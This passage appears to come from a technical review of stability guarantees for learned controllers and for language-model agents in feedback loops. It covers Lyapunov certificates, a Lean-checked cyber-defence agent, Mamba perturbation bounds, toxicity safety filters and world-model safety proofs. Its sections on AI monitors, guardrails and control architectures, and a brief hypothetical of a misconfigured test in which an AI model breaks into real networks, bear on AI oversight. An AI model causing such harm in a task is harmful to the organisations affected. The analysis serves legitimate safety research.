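∇V·f + |∇V·G|ε(x),

where f is the undisturbed closed loop. Their program has to prove three facts:

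1. V is positive away from the target.
2. The worst-case rate is negative outside a small ball around the target.
3. The ball lies inside a level set of V, a region of the form V(x) ≤ c, within the box of states under study.

A state that starts in this level set then never leaves it, and eventually enters and stays in a smaller region around the target.

The verifier uses branch and bound: it computes a lower bound for the required quantity on each box from the value at the centre, and halves every box for which the bound is negative. Tighter bounds require fewer boxes. For example, x² + 0.01 is positive on the interval from -1 to 1. A verifier that uses only the Lipschitz constant, 2, has to cut the interval into 44 pieces to prove this, while one that also uses the slope at each centre and a bound on the second derivative needs 8.

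The saving grows quickly with the number of states n. In the worst case, reaching a precision δ requires a number of boxes proportional to (1/δ)ⁿ with a Lipschitz constant alone, and to (1/δ)^(n/2) with bounds on second derivatives. For six states and a precision of 0.001, these are 10¹⁸ and 10⁹ boxes, apart from constant factors. Wei and colleagues train networks with a preset Lipschitz constant because formulas then also bound the second and third derivatives.

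The table gives their results for two-layer Lyapunov networks. The certified share is the fraction of the box from which the proof guarantees that the state stays bounded. The last column gives the time a desktop graphics processor took to prove that V decreases.

| System | States | Disturbance | Certified share | Share for a linear-quadratic regulator | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
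| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.1 N m torque, plus friction | 72% | 23% | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 0.1 rad/s | 62% | 51% | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 | 40% | 0.1% | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | friction, about 0.01 m/s² | 5.4% | 0.2% | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | wind, 0.003 m/s² | – | – | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | 0.025 N force | – | – | 9.5 h |

dReal, a solver common in earlier work, had not finished the cart-pole problem after four hours. The larger certified regions also correspond to differences in behaviour. When Wei and colleagues started the third-order system from 200 states on the edge of the network's region, the linear-quadratic regulator lost stability in five cases.

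The table also shows the limits of the method. Verification takes 68 times as long for the arm as for the quadrotor, which has two fewer states. The quadrotor's proof covers wind disturbances only up to about one three-thousandth of gravity. It also requires only that V decrease at a rate of 10⁻⁶|x|. At that rate V would take at least an hour and a half to fall by 0.01, although the simulated quadrotor settled within about two seconds. The certificate therefore gives useful information about where the state can go, but almost none about how fast it recovers.

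The guarantee is also not graded, since the final region is the same for the full disturbance as for none. Part of a graded bound is available, because a disturbance d can raise the rate of change of V by at most the product of |d|, the norm of G and the Lipschitz constant of V. The bound would also need a proof that V decreases inside the small ball, but the verifier skips that ball because V and its rate of change are too close to zero there.

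For plants that operate without disturbances, *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) closes this gap with the linear approximation at the target. A bound on the curvature that the approximation neglects gives the radius within which the linear argument is valid. For a magnetically levitated iron ball, the solver covered the states more than 0.04 from the target in scaled units, and the linear argument was valid up to 0.062, so the two regions overlapped.

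A learned certificate can also describe the plant alone. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, learn an inequality V' ≤ s(x, u) that has to hold for every input u, and derive the controller from s by a formula. For x' = px + u and V = x²/2, one choice is

s = 1.5x² + xu + u²/8,

which gives u = -4x and V' ≤ -0.5x². The inequality holds for every p up to 1.5, so the controller stabilizes all of these plants without a new proof. (It actually works up to p = 4.) The result covers only model errors that preserve the inequality, and it gives no bound for outside disturbances.

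### Gains that do not grow with the number of agents

In a line of automated cars, each car may be stable and the line may still amplify a disturbance from front to back. Let eᵢ be the spacing error of car i, and suppose

eᵢ⁺ = 0.5eᵢ + c·eᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ,

where dᵢ is a disturbance. Each car halves its own error at every step. If c = 0.6, a constant error in one car causes an error 1.2 times as large in the next, and the twentieth car behind it has an error 38 times as large. The line is ISS for any fixed number of cars, but its gain grows without limit as cars join.

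String stability rules this out. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use a version of ISS in which the bound on the largest error must be the same for any number of agents. Their sufficient condition gives each agent its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ and requires

Vᵢ⁺ ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours, and the weights γᵢⱼ for each agent add up to at most 1 - ε. The largest V in the network then shrinks by the factor 1 - ε at every step before the disturbance adds at most ψ times its peak. In the long run it is at most ψ/ε times the peak, and the number of agents does not appear. With c = 0.4 in the example, the weights add up to 0.9, so no spacing error can remain above ten times the largest disturbance.

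Zhou and colleagues represent each Vᵢ by a neural network and train it together with the weights γᵢⱼ, which they rescale so that the sums never exceed the limit. A verifier then checks the inequality for each agent, using only the states of that agent and its neighbours. Agents with the same dynamics and equivalent positions in the network can share one certificate. If cars respond only to the car ahead, adding one at the back requires checking only the new car. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to simulated lines of automated and human-driven cars, drone formations and small power grids.

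### The learned model's error as a disturbance

A robust design can also treat a learned model's error as a disturbance, as the first section did with a misjudged growth rate. Suppose a designer learns a model from data and finds a controller that gives the closed loop x⁺ = 0.8x, while the real loop is

x⁺ = 0.8x + e(x) + w, with |e(x)| ≤ ε|x| + 0.01 and |w| ≤ 0.05.

Here e is the model's error and w is an outside disturbance. Then

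|x⁺| ≤ (0.8 + ε)|x| + 0.06,

and the state ends up within 0.06/(0.2 - ε) of the target.

| Relative model error ε | Final bound on the state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 0.19 | 6 |
| 0.2 | none |

This is the discrete-time version of the curve in the first section. The error threshold is 0.2, which is 1 minus the model's decay factor. A policy that imitates a slower controller, such as a predictive controller that takes too long to compute, adds its imitation error to the same sum. If its output is wrong by up to 0.02, the final bound at ε = 0.1 rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

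The calculation assumes that the bound on e holds at every state the loop reaches, but data come from a limited region. Suppose the training data cover only |x| ≤ 1. At ε = 0.1, a state in this region moves to at most 0.96, so the bound remains valid. At ε = 0.19, a state at 1 may move to 1.05, where nobody has measured the error, so the calculated bound of 6 is meaningless. To keep the state in the region, 0.8 + ε + 0.06 must not exceed 1, which lowers the threshold on ε from 0.2 to 0.14.

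A strong disturbance can have the same effect. Let the true error be 0.1x up to x = 1 and 0.1x + 0.5(x - 1) beyond it. All the training data satisfy the bound with ε = 0.1. But any state above 1.25 grows at every step, so a single disturbance that pushes it past 1.25 can make the loop diverge. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee in this example covers disturbances with a peak of up to 0.09 and gives no bound for larger ones.

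### Where the bound on the error comes from

Wei and colleagues point out that the final guarantee is exactly as certain as the bound on the model error. If the bound holds with 95 per cent probability, so does the guarantee. They leave finding the bound to others.

One method measures the error on a grid and fills the gaps with Lipschitz constants. Zhou and colleagues bound the error everywhere in a box by

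largest error on the grid + ½(L₁ + L₂)|Δ|,

where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the model, and |Δ| is the diagonal of one grid cell. The second term appears because the nearest grid point can be half a diagonal away. With four variables, a spacing of 0.1 and both constants equal to 1, it is 0.2, however well the model fits. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a spacing of 0.005, or about 26 billion points for a box two units wide. The constant L₁ must also come from physical knowledge, since no finite set of measurements can prove it.

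They then require V to decrease by an extra margin that covers this error. The condition cannot hold at the target, because without a disturbance its right-hand side is negative there, while V cannot be negative. A proof based on this condition must therefore exclude a neighbourhood of the target, and the resulting bound does not fall to zero when only the disturbance does.

Much less data is needed when the form of the equations is known. Hu and colleagues assume that the plant is x' = AZ(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions, such as products of the states, and only the coefficients A are unknown. They identified the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion with three states, from 300 exact samples. When the data contain errors of bounded total energy, a set of coefficient matrices fits equally well, and Hu and colleagues prove stability for the whole set at once.

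For a scalar plant x' = ax, suppose every measurement of x' may be wrong by up to 0.1. If all samples are at x = 1, the method bounds the error in a by 0.1, whether there are ten samples or a million, because the measurement errors could all have the same sign. Samples at x = 10 reduce the bound to 0.01. The error in a causes a model error proportional to x, which vanishes at the target, so the state can still converge exactly. The theorem assumes that Z contains every function in the true equations and that no outside disturbance acts once the controller is in use.

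Statistical models do not assume that errors combine in the worst possible way. Schoellig and colleagues describe Gaussian processes, which infer a probability distribution over possible plant equations from data and a prior assumption about their smoothness. The distribution is narrow near the data and widens away from them, so the designer can at least see where the model is unreliable. A related method that assumes a fixed list of functions becomes overconfident if the list is wrong. The probability that an error bound holds must also apply to all states together. If a bound held with 95 per cent probability at each state separately, and the failures were independent, it would hold at 100 successive states with a probability of 0.6 per cent.

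### Safety filters around a learned policy

A safety filter needs no proof about the learned policy whose inputs it corrects. Take the plant x⁺ = 0.8x + u + e(x) + w with the same bounds on e and w, and the limits -1 ≤ x ≤ 1. For the upper limit the filter allows inputs up to

1 - 0.8x - (ε|x| + 0.01) - 0.05.

At x = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.13. It would be 0.28 with an exact model and no disturbance, so uncertainty reduces the policy's room by more than half.

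If the model error and the disturbance together exceed their assumed bounds by up to E, the next state exceeds the limit by at most E. The filter starts again from the new measurement at every step, so the violation does not accumulate as long as the actuator can supply the necessary correction. The safety guarantee is therefore graded even if the policy behaves erratically. The policy may still be useless, since one that oscillates between the two limits also passes the filter.

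If the training data cover |x| ≤ 1, the filter's two limits also keep the state in the region where the bound on e is valid, whatever inputs the policy requests. At ε = 0.1 the filter always has an allowed input, because u = 0 takes every state in the region to |x| ≤ 0.96. Above ε = 0.14, it must use a nonzero input near the limits to push the state back.

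## Language models and AI agents inside a feedback loop, 2024 to 2026

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a program carries out instructions in that text, such as changing a controller's setpoint or running a command on a computer, and returns the result to the model, the model and the program form a closed loop. A language model used in this way is an agent. Several groups have applied ISS, barrier functions and Lipschitz bounds to such loops or to the networks inside them.

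### Five requirements

A graded guarantee for a loop with a language model needs the same five things as one for an aircraft or a motor.

1. **A measure of how large a departure is.** No bound can shrink with a departure that has no size. In the scalar loop of the first section, the measure was the peak of w.
2. **A nominal loop that recovers.** When the restoring force is gone and x' = w, even a tiny disturbance accumulates indefinitely.
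3. **A bound on departures that holds in use.** An error bound for a learned model, for example, is worth nothing outside the region its data cover.
4. **A gain small enough to be informative.** The bound has to exclude something that could otherwise happen.
5. **No jumps caused by discrete choices.** The predictive controller with a two-step horizon lost all robustness because its best plan changed abruptly. Discrete systems can have graded guarantees, but only after the designer has chosen a way to count errors.

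### The language model as a slow supervisor

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey language models in networked control and propose a common description. The model does not drive the plant. It sets the parameters θ of a conventional controller, which reacts within milliseconds, while the model's calls are seconds or minutes apart. At call k,

θ(tₖ) = Λ(D(tₖ), c(tₖ)),

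where Λ is the language model, D the measurements and logs, and c the context, such as a goal in plain language. Until the next call the controller κ applies

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)).

(A networked controller also uses estimates of its neighbours' states.) The model's mistakes appear as an error δ relative to the ideal parameters θ*:

θ = θ* + δ, with P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε).

If κ has Lipschitz constant L in its parameters, a parameter error δ makes the input wrong by at most L|δ|. If the loop with ideal parameters is also ISS with respect to input errors, the state should end up within a distance of its target that scales with the model's error and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each application must supply its own assumptions about κ, β and the timing of the calls.

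The effect of a model's error depends heavily on which parameter the model sets. Suppose the inner loop is x' = -(x - r) and the model chooses the reference r. If r is wrong by δ, the state's deviation e from the ideal reference obeys e' = -e + δ, which is the scalar loop with a gain of 1. A reference that is wrong by 0.1 therefore leaves the state wrong by 0.1.

If the language model instead chooses the feedback gain k in x' = x - kx + w, where the ideal value is 2, an error δ in k changes the input by δ·x. The Lipschitz constant is therefore |x|, which has no upper limit. The error acts as an error in the plant model, and the loop becomes unstable when k falls below 1. Du and Chan's list of possible parameters includes both references and gains, but only the reference case gives a bound for errors of every size.

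The template meets the requirement that the loop recover, because an engineer can prove ISS for a conventional inner loop. The bound on departures is harder to obtain, because estimating β requires knowing θ*, the best decision in each situation. Engineers who could compute θ* would have little need for the language model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Du and Chan allow β to have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible. The ISS bound depends on the largest error. Over N calls, the probability that at least one error exceeds ε is at most Nβ(ε). The table gives the ε at which Nβ(ε) equals 5 per cent, as a multiple of a typical error s.

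| Calls | β = e^(-ε/s) | β = (s/ε)² | β = s/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 447 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 | 4,472 | 20,000,000 |

With the exponential tail, a deployment 10,000 times as long roughly doubles the bound. With the heavier tails, the bound soon exceeds anything a plant could tolerate. Using averages does not solve this, because the mean square of the error can be infinite in the third column and the mean itself can be infinite in the fourth. A bound for one chosen moment is easier to prove, because the effect of old errors on the inner loop dies out and only recent calls matter. But a user who wants the plant to survive a year of operation needs a bound that holds for all moments together.

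Clipping the references to between -1 and 1 before the controller uses them removes the tail of large errors, because no error can then exceed 2, whatever the model outputs. This bound requires no assumption about the model, but it is no better than saying that the state stays in the permitted range.

### Mode switches and token flips

The parameters may also include a mode index that selects one of several controllers. The difference between two indices has no meaning as a size, so the Lipschitz condition doesn't apply. Switching can also destabilize a loop although no single choice is wrong. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* points out that individually stable matrices can produce unbounded trajectories under switching. For example, take two modes:

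Mode A: x₁⁺ = 2x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0
Mode B: x₁⁺ = 0 and x₂⁺ = 2x₁

Either mode alone brings every state to zero within two steps. Alternating between them from (0, 1) gives (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, with the nonzero entry doubling at every step.

A slow supervisor has an advantage here, because the state reaches zero if each mode stays in force for two steps. More generally, suppose each mode can enlarge a deviation by a factor of C at first and then shrinks it by a factor of ρ per step. Switching is safe if every mode lasts at least τ steps, where Cρ^τ < 1. For C = 4 and ρ = 0.9, that means at least 14 steps. The language model's latency can enforce such a minimum, but it also prolongs the effect of a bad choice. If the selected mode lets the state grow by 10 per cent per second and the next call comes 30 seconds later, the deviation grows 17-fold.

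Jumps also arise inside the language model, because it has to turn continuous scores into one token. *How Stable Is the Next Token?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure of how far the model's internal state can move before its leading prediction changes significantly. Each token's score is the dot product of the final internal state and that token's vector. For example, if the two leading scores differ by 0.1 and the difference between their vectors has length 2, the smallest change in the state that reverses their order has length 0.1/2, or 0.05. A larger change may replace "open" with "close".

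In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the measure correlated with effective prompts and revealed instabilities that perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text, did not detect. It is a robustness margin for one token in one context, so a 500-token plan has 500 such margins, and the first token that flips changes the context for every later token.

### A machine-checked certificate for a cyber-defence agent

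Prinos, Brush and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Agentic Control*, claim an ISS certificate for an agent that defends a company's network, with a proof checked in Lean. They work at Horizon3.ai, a security company. The plant is a graph of possible attacks, in which each edge is an attacker's action on some machine and has a probability that the defences block it. The quantity to keep small is the attacker's best expected payoff,

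S = the maximum over all paths of (probability that no step is blocked) × (largest payoff on the path).

A path with blocking probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and a largest payoff of 0.9 contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Probabilities, payoffs and S all lie between 0 and 1.

The language model calls nine deterministic tools, including one that simulates the next round, and then picks up to three defensive policies per round from a finite catalogue. It never computes S or edits the graph, and the software ignores any proposal outside the catalogue. The attacker, also a language model in some tests, adds edges from its own finite catalogue of techniques.

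The Lyapunov function is V = S + θ, where θ is the defender's average uncertainty about the edges it knows. The theorem bounds the next value of V by

V - α(S) + γ - (reduction in uncertainty from new observations),

where α is a class K function and γ is the largest payoff among the attacker's new edges, reduced by the share that existing defences neutralise. Because deployed policies can only raise the blocking probabilities, the theorem is meant to hold for any controller that chooses from the catalogue.

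Prinos and colleagues tested three controllers on one graph with 44 edges, a catalogue of 30 defensive actions and 66 attack techniques. The two language models are from Anthropic.

| Controller | Final S |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule: deploy whatever lowers S most now | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.34 in all 40 runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 in 19 runs, 0.85 to 0.90 in 21 |

Sonnet 4 deployed the same five policies as the fixed rule and added two more, for multi-factor authentication and cloud applications, which cut off the attacker's other routes. Haiku 4.5 often failed to recheck the graph after the attacker changed it. Neither model deployed a policy from outside the catalogue in 420 deployments.

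A larger test used 282 graphs from penetration tests at 161 organisations, with simulated sensors and the fixed rule as the controller. Prinos and colleagues checked the ISS claim by comparing each jump in S with γ = 1.0. The largest jump was 0.74, and they treat the difference as a safety margin.

But a quantity between 0 and 1 can never jump by more than 1, so a defender that did nothing or switched protections off at random would have passed the same test. If existing defences neutralised four fifths of every new technique's payoff, the formula would put γ at 0.2 or less, which would exclude most harmful jumps. In the tests, however, the defences blocked only 67 of 890 attacker actions in advance.

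The theorem's condition for ISS shows the same problem. The defender's progress in each round must exceed γ plus the uncertainty that new edges add. Observations can contribute at most the current average uncertainty, which starts at 0.15, so with γ = 1 the defender would have to lower S by more than 0.85 in every round. Without any attacker, it lowered the average S by 0.10 in total, from 0.51 to 0.41.

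The loop's ability to recover is also doubtful. A class K function α is positive whenever S is, so without an attacker V would have to keep falling until S reached zero. On 139 of the 282 graphs, the catalogue contained no policy for the edges that mattered, so S did not fall at all and no α fits those graphs. When the attacker was active, S settled at about 0.85, well above its starting average.

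The theorem also includes the claim that uncertainty decays geometrically, but its update rule does not produce geometric decay in long runs. With the stated noise variance of 0.05, an uncertainty of 0.15 falls to 0.038 after one observation and 0.021 after two, but after k observations it is roughly 0.05/k. The tests lasted at most ten rounds, so the discrepancy made little practical difference.

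None of this means that Lean accepted a faulty proof. The formal proof assumes some steps, including that S cannot rise when blocking improves, and the argument that the attacker eventually runs out of useful techniques is informal. Lean also cannot check whether a definition captures what an engineer needs, as Doll and Shames stressed about their own Lean library. The bound on departures is also an assumption about attackers, and it fails if someone uses a technique not in the catalogue or reaches a machine not in the graph.

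### Bounds on Mamba's internal state

Another line of work bounds the network itself. Mamba is an architecture for language models and other sequence models that reads its input one step at a time and carries an internal state, as the recurrent networks in the previous section do. Each number h in that state follows

h⁺ = Ah + (1 - A)c, with A = e^(-λΔ).

The new value of h is a weighted average of its old value and c. Both c and the timescale Δ depend on the current input, and λ is a fixed decay rate. If |c| never exceeds M and |h| starts no larger than M, then |h| never exceeds M.

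*A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba* bounds how far a small change in the input can move the state h. These bounds grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, explain why an earlier bound by Cao and colleagues grows in the same way. That bound measures a change in Δ by its absolute size d. Such a change can alter A by almost λd, which can add as much as 2Mλd to the gap between the original and the changed run. When Δ is close to zero, the state barely decays, so these additions accumulate over the sequence.

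Humphries and Midgley measure the change as a ratio instead. If the two timescales differ by at most a factor e^ρ, then A changes by at most (e^ρ - 1)(1 - A), which also becomes small when Δ does. With η as the largest change in c, the gap obeys

|gap⁺| ≤ A|gap| + (1 - A)E, where E = η + 2M(e^ρ - 1).

The right side is a weighted average of the old gap and E. Two runs that start together therefore never differ by more than E, however long the sequence. For M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.01, E is 0.0201, and Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap comes close to 0.0100. They also compare E with the bound 2M + η, which holds without any analysis of the timescale. E is smaller only if ρ is below ln 2, or about 0.69. The cyber-defence certificate has no such comparison.

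The certified gain for a whole block of the network is far too large to be useful. Humphries and Midgley trained a small two-block model to predict price changes from one day of trading data for SPY, an exchange-traded fund. The certified gain of one block was 9.3 million, so the bound allows a change of one millionth in its normalised input to change its output by up to 9.3. The certified gains were between 300,000 and 3.2 million times as large as the largest gains their gradient attacks produced. Most of this gap comes from assuming the worst possible input at every stage. A similar calculation for small changes to a known input came within a factor of 13 of the attacks, but such a bound is no use for unseen inputs.

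These results bound changes in a model's internal numbers, not harm. In a text model, a large internal change may leave the answer the same, while a small one may change a token that matters. The bounds relate more closely to harm when the network predicts a physical quantity. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses Mamba as the plant model in a predictive controller, where a bound on its output error could determine how far to tighten the constraints. The paper leaves a complete stability analysis to later work and says the analysis still needs Lipschitz bounds. With gains in the millions, the constraints would have to be so tight that the controller could not satisfy them.

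### A disturbance budget for text generation

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, bound a quantity more closely related to harm. They treat a transformer, the architecture of most language models, as a continuous system with depth as time. A classifier assigns a toxicity score to the last token's internal representation, and h is how far this score is below a threshold. A filter adjusts the first token's representation to keep h positive. Earlier barrier filters allowed h to come arbitrarily close to zero. The new filter is meant to keep h above 0.1 and to bring it back to 0.3 whenever it falls lower.

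Suppose the adjustment that reaches the network is wrong by up to δ. With the settings in their simulation,

h' ≥ w(h) - Gδ,

where w is the rate at which the filter restores the distance and G is the largest effect that the adjustment can have on the filter's constraint. Between h = 0.1 and h = 0.3, w is positive, with a peak of 0.117. The guaranteed distance is the largest h at which w(h) equals Gδ, provided that generation starts at least that far from the threshold and is not already losing distance too fast.

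| Gδ | Guaranteed distance from the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.117 | 0.19 |
| above 0.117 | none |

This is a graded guarantee with a threshold, like the one for a misjudged growth rate in the first section. It also covers errors in the classifier. If the filter uses a smooth approximation whose score is off by at most 0.04, at least 0.06 of a 0.1 margin remains.

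The simulation of a two-token transformer gives the budget little support. Without disturbance, 1.3 per cent of 150 runs came closer than 0.1. With δ = 0.10, 42 per cent came that close, and 18 per cent crossed the toxicity threshold, compared with 55 per cent for an earlier filter. That disturbance is within the budget only if G is below 1.17. The theorem assumes a continuously updated filter, but the simulation updates it in steps, so the breaches do not refute the theorem. Singh and colleagues say their results do not yet confirm the budget, and they claim nothing about deployed models. The new filter also used 56 times as much control effort as the earlier one.

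The budget covers errors in the filter's own intervention, not hostile prompts. For errors in the transformer model, the paper only sketches an argument. The model also leaves out the random choice of tokens, so it contains no discrete jumps. Even a perfect version would limit only the harm that the classifier recognises, and polite instructions for a dangerous act may have a low toxicity score.

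### When the world model is wrong

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious approach. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. Prinos and colleagues list the proposal among approaches that lack a machine-checked stability guarantee for the whole loop.

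Such a proof is relative to the world model, just as a proof of nominal stability is relative to w = 0. To make it degrade gradually, one needs a distance between the world model and the world. Let ε be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of next states. One can then match runs in the world model with runs in the real world so that they part ways at any given step with probability at most ε. If the verifier has proved a violation probability of at most p over H steps, the real probability is at most

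p + Hε.

This bound falls to p as ε goes to zero. With p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁴, it allows a violation probability of about 1 per cent over 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps it exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee. The bound grows with the number of steps because it assumes that every departure is permanent.

The bound is better if the loop recovers from errors. Suppose the world model predicts the next state to within ε, and the distance between any two trajectories is multiplied by a factor ρ < 1 at each step, as incremental ISS would allow. The real trajectory then stays within ε/(1 - ρ) of the predicted one for all time, or within 10ε for ρ = 0.9. For this to imply safety, the verifier has to prove that the predicted trajectory stays more than 10ε away from every unacceptable state. The specification must therefore define the distance between states as well as which states are unacceptable.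 Many social or digital harms have no agreed measure of distance, and few real environments return an AI system to its planned course after a mistake.

The bound on ε would also have to hold in every state the system reaches. An optimizer searching the world model for the best plan may favour plans that look good only because the model is wrong. In the probabilistic version, ε covers the worst state and action, so one wrong entry can make it large. If the world model rules out any outside effect of a command that always has one, ε is 1, even if every other prediction is perfect.

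### An assumption without a size

A mistake in setting up a test can make a world model wrong in this way. Suppose a company tests an AI model's hacking skills on practice machines, but a wrong setting also lets it reach real ones. The AI model may then break into another organisation's network while following the test's instructions.

The safety of such an evaluation depends on the assumption that the model's targets belong to the test. An engineer has no obvious way to measure a departure from that assumption, but could count the wrong settings, the outside machines within reach, or the hours until someone noticed. These counts may disagree, and none of them limits the damage, since a single wrong setting can expose one machine or thousands. A separate cap on outgoing connections would at least limit their number. With a cap of ten per hour and a daily review, a mistake could lead to at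 most 240 connections before the next review. But someone could also set the cap wrongly, and one connection may be enough to do serious harm.

### Certifying only the surrounding architecture

Since no one can yet prove a useful bound for a large language model, many researchers propose to certify only the system around it, as the safety filters in the previous section do. Such a certificate remains valid when the operator replaces the model, which Prinos and colleagues count as an advantage of their approach. Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model acts more directly on the plant. They are strongest when the model writes code that engineers verify before installation, weaker when it supervises a certified controller, and almost absent when it issues robot commands directly.

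The system around a model can correct its actions as well as block them. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) point out that refusing to act is not always safe, as with a car in traffic. Their guardrail monitors an agent's actions and replaces risky ones with safe ones, and it can be used with any model. In simulated driving and online commerce, it steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their performance on the task. These tests measured harms directly rather than through proxy scores. However, the evidence is experimental, and the guardrail relies on a learned representation of the world whose errors have no proved bound.

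The main objection to this approach is that a guarantee for every possible model can be no better than the worst permitted outputs allow. In the earlier example, the inner loop x' = -(x - r) with references clipped to between -R and R keeps the state within R of zero for any language model. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 in this way requires R = 0.1, which leaves almost no range for the model's references. A wider range allows more useful references, but the accuracy then depends on which ones the model outputs.

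In the cyber-defence experiment, the same certificate applied to runs that ended with S at 0.34 and runs that ended with it at 0.90, so a user who needs the lower value has to rely on evidence about the model. Prinos and colleagues recommend monitoring the difference between the true S and the defender's estimate while the system runs. This difference exceeded 0.1 at the end of 21 of the 40 Haiku runs, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off in those runs. But both sides in the experiment had full access to the true graph, and the defender of a live network doesn't have the true S to compare with the estimate.
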